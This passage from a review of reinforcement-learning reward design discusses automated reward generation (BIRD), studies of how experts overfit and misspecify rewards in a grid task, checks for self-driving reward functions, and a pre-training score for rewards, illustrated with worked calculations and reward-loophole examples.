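| HumanoidBench (walking, crawling) | 67 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

The errors in the last two rows go in opposite directions. On Assistax the raters were too generous because they saw the arm reach the patient but often couldn't tell whether the tool touched the right spot or how hard it pressed. HumanoidBench gave credit for movement that the raters didn't regard as walking or crawling.

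HumanoidBench's reference reward for walking multiplies terms for being upright, moving at up to 1 m/s and using little effort. The crawling reward combines terms for speed and effort with terms for keeping low and staying inside a tunnel. Neither reward has a term for how the legs should move. Nine of the 67 clips of trained policies earned more than 75% of the reference score. The robots flailed their limbs in these clips, and the raters judged all nine unnatural.

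This might have been a quirk of the learning algorithms, so the researchers wrote two controllers by hand to test the rewards themselves. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both scored about as high as the trained policies. A normal walk presumably scores about as well, so training settles on whichever gait it finds first, as it did with the odd gaits of the Gym humanoid in 2018.

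The study is small, with only two raters, both co-authors. Most clips had one rating. On the clips that both rated, they agreed well about completion (a correlation of 0.83) but less about naturalness (0.54). On HumanoidBench, 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible, so there was little to disagree about. Their familiarity with these tasks is also unlikely to explain why they disliked a robot that rocks in place. The correlations for the other suites are less reliable.

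### Does automation remove the difficulty or move it?

In BIRD, most of the methods that use a score rank their candidate rewards on HumanoidBench by the robot's return under the reference reward, which is written by hand. The language model is not given that formula, but the method keeps whichever generated reward leads to the highest return under it. These methods therefore still depend on a hand-written reward to evaluate the robot, and a loophole in that reward carries over to the generated one.

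How much this matters depends on the task. An engineer who wants a block in a certain place can write the test for success in one line, and would have needed that test anyway. Automation then saves the engineer from choosing the intermediate reward terms and their weights. The human ratings on Meta-World suggest that the test is usually sound, but it has gaps. BIRD counts a Meta-World attempt as successful if the arm meets the condition at any single step, so an arm that pushes a puck through the target and out the other side would pass.

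For a walking robot, a test for success is as hard to write as the reward. Average forward speed, an obvious choice, would catch a robot that rocks in place, provided the average includes negative speeds. It would miss one that hops in the right direction while facing backwards. Each fix adds another term, and the metric starts to look like the walking rewards with a dozen terms.

Policies that score well can also be dangerous. On Assistax, a policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well under the reference reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, about the weight of a 300 kg object, which the researchers note is enough to cause severe pain. Someone tuning the reward by hand might have noticed this in the video or the force readings, but a search that trains 40 policies and keeps the one with the top score has no step at which a person would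 notice it.

Ma and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to run, replacing the automatic record of each attempt with a person's description of what was wrong. The resulting robot did worse on the task metric, speed, reaching 5.58 against 7.53 for the one trained on the best automatic reward, but 15 of 20 people who watched videos of both preferred it.

Models that judge video cost less than human raters, but BIRD's results suggest where they fall short. When judging poor policies, Claude Opus 5 matched the benchmark scores about as closely as the human raters did, but its average error almost doubled for high-scoring policies, to 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. The judge is therefore least useful late in the search, when it has to choose between good policies. Video also doesn't show contact force and makes speed hard to estimate. The researchers recommend giving the judge those measurements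 directly, so an engineer again has to decide which quantities matter.

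## How experts write reward functions

Experts have mostly written reward functions by trial and error. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports that 92% of the 24 practitioners surveyed said they had designed their most recent reward function this way. It also tests how trial and error affects the resulting rewards, first in computational experiments and then by observing people as they design them.

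### A grid with food and water

The test task, Hungry Thirsty, is a small grid with food in one corner, water in another and some walls between them. At each step the agent moves one square, eats or drinks. It is hungry unless it ate in the last step, and it can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. It has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step, and stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. An episode lasts 200 steps. The task metric is the number of steps at which the agent isn't hungry.

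A reward function here is just four numbers, one for each condition the agent can be in:

[hungry and thirsty, hungry only, thirsty only, neither]

The task metric is [0, 0, 1, 1]. A designer can shape the reward by adding a bonus when the agent is not thirsty, since it can eat only then, or a penalty when it is hungry.

### Overfitting a reward

In most of machine learning, overfitting means tuning a model so closely to one set of data that it does worse on others. Booth and colleagues call a reward overfitted if it outperforms another reward under the algorithm and settings the designer used, but does worse than that reward across a wider range of algorithms and settings.

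Researchers trained a Q-learner on 5,196 different rewards, ten times each, and ranked the rewards by the task metric. Then they changed one setting and ranked the rewards again. They compared the rankings by *Kendall's tau*, which is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones score 0.

| What changed | Kendall's tau |
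|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.8 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 to 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 to 0.05 | 0.11 |

At a rank correlation of 0.07, a reward that beat another under the first setting also beat it under the second about 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Some of the disagreement is probably noise, since rankings based on ten runs per reward would differ somewhat even if the same setting were repeated.

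Booth and colleagues ran the extreme cases another 1,000 times, enough to rule out noise as the explanation. With the reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], the agent was fed for about 47 of the 200 steps on average over training when the discount factor was 0.8, and for about 6 when it was 0.99. An engineer who tuned this reward at 0.8 would have thought it fairly good. The gap likely arises because an endless run of −1 is worth −5 at the first discount factor and −100 at the second. If the learner's estimates start near zero, they take much longer to fall to −100, and until they do, the learner keeps trying whatever it has tried least.

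Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. Booth and colleagues trained four algorithms on 107 human-written rewards, and tau was between −0.08 and 0.13 in five of the six comparisons between algorithms. The exception was PPO and A2C, two related algorithms, with a tau of 0.25. For both, the best of the 107 rewards was the plain task metric.

If researchers tune a reward with their own algorithm and then use that reward to compare the algorithm with another, the other algorithm is at a disadvantage. Booth and colleagues suggest defining the reward twice, once as a fixed statement of the task for judging results and once as a setting to tune along with the learning rate.

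### Thirty people and one hour

Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people an hour to train the best agent they could by choosing the reward, the algorithm and its settings. Participants earned $40, plus $10 if their agent finished in the top ten. All the available algorithms could learn the task from the reward [0, 0, 1, 1].

Nevertheless, 97% of the participants shaped the reward. They tried 4.1 different rewards on average. One participant reasoned about the best and worst conditions, then said of the last number, "I'll just assign some arbitrary small value".

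To check each submitted reward, Booth and colleagues computed its best policy without trial-and-error learning and compared it with the best policy for the task metric. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the submitted rewards led to the right behaviour. When they were in opposite corners, only 47% did, and the other 53% failed to describe the task.

They also looked for overfitting among the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easy layout. Of these, 15 had discarded a better reward. Participant P20, for example, tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1] and then submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100]. With DDQN, a version of Q-learning that uses neural networks, the agent stayed fed for about 28 steps per episode under the first reward and 0.2 under the second. The larger numbers may explain the difference, since neural networks often learn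 badly from large rewards.

The criterion for overfitting was lenient, though. A final reward counted as overfit if one earlier reward beat it by 4 fed steps per episode under any of three standard algorithms, so a few of the 15 cases may be due to luck.

### Why drinking forever pays

Participant P25 assigned a reward of 1.0 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 to being only hungry, −0.35 to being only thirsty, and −1.0 to being both. P25 reasoned that being free of thirst is better than being free of hunger. This is a sensible way to rank individual states, because an agent that isn't thirsty is ready to eat. But the best policy under this reward function is to stand at the water and drink for the whole episode.

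Suppose the food is 9 steps from the water, the longest distance in the 4 × 4 grid that most participants used. On a lucky trip the agent collects:

- 9 steps out, hungry only: 9 × 0.3 = 2.7
- about 9 steps of eating: 9 × 1 = 9
- the step on which thirst returns: −0.35
- 9 steps back, hungry and thirsty: 9 × −1 = −9
- a drink: 0.3

A lucky trip earns a total of 2.65 over 29 steps, while standing at the water for the same number of steps earns 29 × 0.3 = 8.7. In 61% of trips, the agent gets thirsty on the way out and has to turn back without eating.

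The table gives the average reward per step, including failed trips and assuming a drink always removes thirst. P23, another participant, submitted [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0].

| Reward | Staying at the water | Going for food 3 steps away | Going for food 9 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task metric, [0, 0, 1, 1] | 0 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| P25 | 0.30 | 0.32 | −0.08 |
| P23 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| P25, with −1 for "hungry only" | −1 | −0.01 | −0.58 |

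P23's reward works when the food is near and fails when it is far, as Booth and colleagues found. Under P25's reward, the two choices are nearly tied even in the easy layout. The reward in the last row fixes this by scoring both hungry conditions −1 and everything else higher, so an agent that sometimes eats always does better than one that never eats.

In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) trained agents on two rewards that differ only in their second value. Agents trained with [−5, 0, 3.25, 5] were fed for about 32 steps per episode on average, compared with about 1 step for those trained with [−5, 1.5, 3.25, 5].

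Booth and colleagues trace the mistake to how people think about rewards. In their notes from the sessions, 83% of the participants reasoned like P25, scoring how good it is to be in each condition. But a learning algorithm adds up the scores over the episode, so a small score that the agent can collect at every step may outweigh a large one that takes effort to reach. Only 30% of the participants mentioned this. One of them, P23, said that an agent rewarded for being hungry but not thirsty would stay at the water, but still submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 for that condition.

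Potential-based shaping would have been a safe way to express P25's idea, because waiting at the water would then earn almost nothing.

### Eight checks on rewards for driving

Before the grid experiments, some of the same researchers had examined published rewards for self-driving cars. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, reviewed 19 papers and studied ten of them closely, writing to the researchers for details that the papers left out. They propose eight checks that an engineer can do without training anything, or with only a look at the trained policy:

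| Check | What counts as a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Rewarding a way of driving, such as keeping to the lane's centre, without a guarantee that the best policy stays the same | At least 13 of 19 papers used shaping, and none of the 8 studied closely gave a guarantee |
| 2. Order of preference | A higher return for behaviour that people agree is worse | 7 of 9 |
| 3. Tolerance of risk | Accepting more risk than people would | 9 of 9 |
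| 4. Loopholes | Rewarding a bad habit that the policy has learned | One clear case |
| 5. Missing outcomes | Leaving out something that matters, such as passengers' comfort | 10 of 10 |
| 6. Overlapping terms | Counting the same outcome twice | Not counted |
| 7. Trial and error | Tuning the reward until the policy looks right | All 8 whose researchers described their process |
| 8. Incomplete description | Omitting the reward, the discount factor, the length of a step or what ends an episode | 9 of 10 |

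A reward function that fails any of the first five checks is faulty, while failing one of the last three is a warning. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) at first treated missing outcomes as a warning too. The bicycle that rode in circles is a typical failure of the fourth check. Knox and colleagues think such blatant loopholes are absent from the driving papers because trial and error removes them before publication.

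The second check compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with a car that stays parked. Jianyu Chen and colleagues used a reward that, for every tenth of a second, adds up

- the speed in metres per second, up to 5, after which the reward falls again
- −0.5 times the square of the steering angle
- −10 for a collision
- −1 for leaving the lane
- −0.1 for time

At speeds up to 5 m/s, the speed term adds 10 per metre driven, so the collision penalty cancels only one metre of progress. A car that drives 50 m in 10 seconds and then crashes gets 500 for speed, minus 10 for time and 10 for the collision, which totals 480. A car that stays parked until the 50-second limit gets −50. The collision penalty would have to exceed 540 for the parked car to score higher, and it would have to be larger still if the other car drove further before crashing.

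The third check asks how often a car may crash before parking becomes the better choice. David Isele and colleagues trained a car to cross a junction with a simple reward of 1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every fifth of a second. It passes the second check, since waiting out the 20-second limit costs only 1. Suppose a crossing takes 5 seconds. A successful one is then worth 0.75 and a crash halfway about −10.1. If a fraction q of attempts end in a crash, trying is as good as waiting when

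(1 − q) × 0.75 − q × 10.1 = −1

which gives q = 0.16. Under this reward, a car that crashes on nearly one crossing in six is as good as one that never sets off. To bring this down to one in 10,000, the collision penalty would have to be about 17,500.

Knox and colleagues converted such figures into kilometres per crash for nine papers. Even under the strictest reward function, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American would score higher by driving than by staying parked. One of the nine papers was about a racing video game, so real-world safety standards don't apply to it.

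Designers have a good reason to set collision penalties low. An untrained policy crashes constantly, so under a realistic penalty it would learn to stay parked, much as ANYmal learned to stand still under strong penalties on effort. Knox and colleagues accept this but object to keeping the penalty low permanently. They suggest starting low and raising the penalty to its true value as the driving improves, as Hwangbo and colleagues did with their walking robot.

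### From grids and cars to robots

Neither Booth and colleagues nor Knox and colleagues studied robot arms or legs. Booth and colleagues used one toy task with four numbers to choose. Their experts were 17 doctoral students, 5 master's students, 7 undergraduates and one postdoctoral researcher, who could qualify by having passed a course that covered reinforcement learning in depth. They had an hour, whereas Hwangbo and colleagues report spending about two days on a reward for walking. Knox and colleagues chose their ten papers arbitrarily from a small field, and they admit that deciding which outcomes are missing from a reward is subjective.

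Robotics researchers have also made the mistake of rewarding a useful intermediate state at every step. The Lego arm that kept holding its brick and the simulated hands that held the scissors slightly open both got this kind of reward, as P25's agent did whenever its thirst was quenched.

Overfitting is harder to demonstrate on robots because nobody can train thousands of rewards on a humanoid under several algorithms. The closest evidence is the survival bonus, which helped a two-legged walker under one algorithm but kept a humanoid standing still under another, though the robots also differed. The near-zero correlation in the grid result probably overstates the problem for robots, because engineers usually test robot rewards with a few well-known algorithms at similar discount factors.

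The finding that 97% shaped the reward applies least to robotics. Shaping was unnecessary in the grid because an agent wandering among 16 or 36 squares soon finds the food, but a robot arm that has to grasp a brick often needs shaping.

The checks for driving rewards also work well on other tasks, because they need only the reward formula and a few imagined episodes. An engineer can calculate the return for doing nothing, for succeeding and for the worst likely failure. Doing so would have shown that the cart-pole reward favours dropping the pole at once.

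### Scoring a reward before training

Muslimani and colleagues introduced the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* to measure how closely a reward function's ranking of episodes matches a human's. A person who knows the task ranks some recorded episodes from best to worst. A program then ranks the same episodes by their return under the proposed reward and discount factor. The coefficient is Kendall's tau between the two rankings, adjusted for ties, and runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

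In one example, a car gets a return of 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward function ranks it above parking. A person would prefer parking to a 10% risk of a crash. The safe drive, parking, the crash and the risky policy form six pairs, and the person's ranking agrees with the reward function's on five of them. The coefficient is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs, which gives (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

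The calculation requires no training and no reference reward. Potential-based shaping doesn't change the result if the compared episodes begin in the same way and continue indefinitely. But the coefficient can only reveal faults that show up in the chosen episodes. If no episode includes an agent standing at the water, the coefficient can't reveal that a reward favours this behaviour.

In the 2025 study, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of finished rewards for Hungry Thirsty. They had a ranking of 12 episodes, which stood in for an expert's opinion but came from the task metric. Each participant worked under three conditions, with these average results:

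| What participants saw | Chose the better reward | Workload (1 to 7) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two rewards only | 65% | 3.19 | 661 s |
| Also the coefficient | 93% | 1.96 | 334 s |
| Also a chart of both rankings | 95% | 1.83 | 393 s |

Guessing would give 50%. The improvements in accuracy and workload were statistically significant, but the differences in time were not. The times also don't include the work of producing the ranking. Three participants chose correctly every time without any help.

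The choices were also easier than they look. In 11 of the 12 pairs, only one reward had a positive number for "hungry only", and that one always trained worse. Anyone who had learned to avoid P25's mistake could have chosen correctly in those 11 pairs without a coefficient.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave a harder test to eleven other practitioners, all with a master's degree or a doctorate. Each had to choose eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated craft that must touch down between two flags. The weights cover terms such as progress towards the pad, tilt, engine use and crashing. Everyone could watch 15 pairs of recorded landings, see which landing in each pair the expert preferred, and check the return their weights gave each one. Six of the eleven also saw the coefficient, which updated each time they changed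 a weight.

When the researchers then trained agents on the final weights, the agents landed on the pad in 63% of attempts with the first group's weights and 20% with the second's. Participants with the coefficient also reported about 30% less workload. But the groups were very small. The second group's average and standard error were both 0.20, which is what would result if one reward function always worked and four never did. If one more person in that group had found good weights, much of the gap would have disappeared.

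Participants still changed their weights 44 times on average with the coefficient, compared with 50 times without it. Muslimani and colleagues therefore had a program find the weights that best matched the expert's choices on 148 pairs of landings. Agents trained on these weights reached the pad 70% of the time, about as often as agents trained on weights that people had tuned with the coefficient. Agents trained on the reward that ships with Lunar Lander reached it 100% of the time.

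For Reacher, a two-jointed arm, researchers used thousands of human preferences to train a neural network to produce the reward, instead of writing a formula. Arms trained on this learned reward averaged −23.3 on the task's own reward, while arms trained directly on the task's own reward averaged −3.5. An arm that stays 20 cm from its target for the whole episode without using its motors scores −10.
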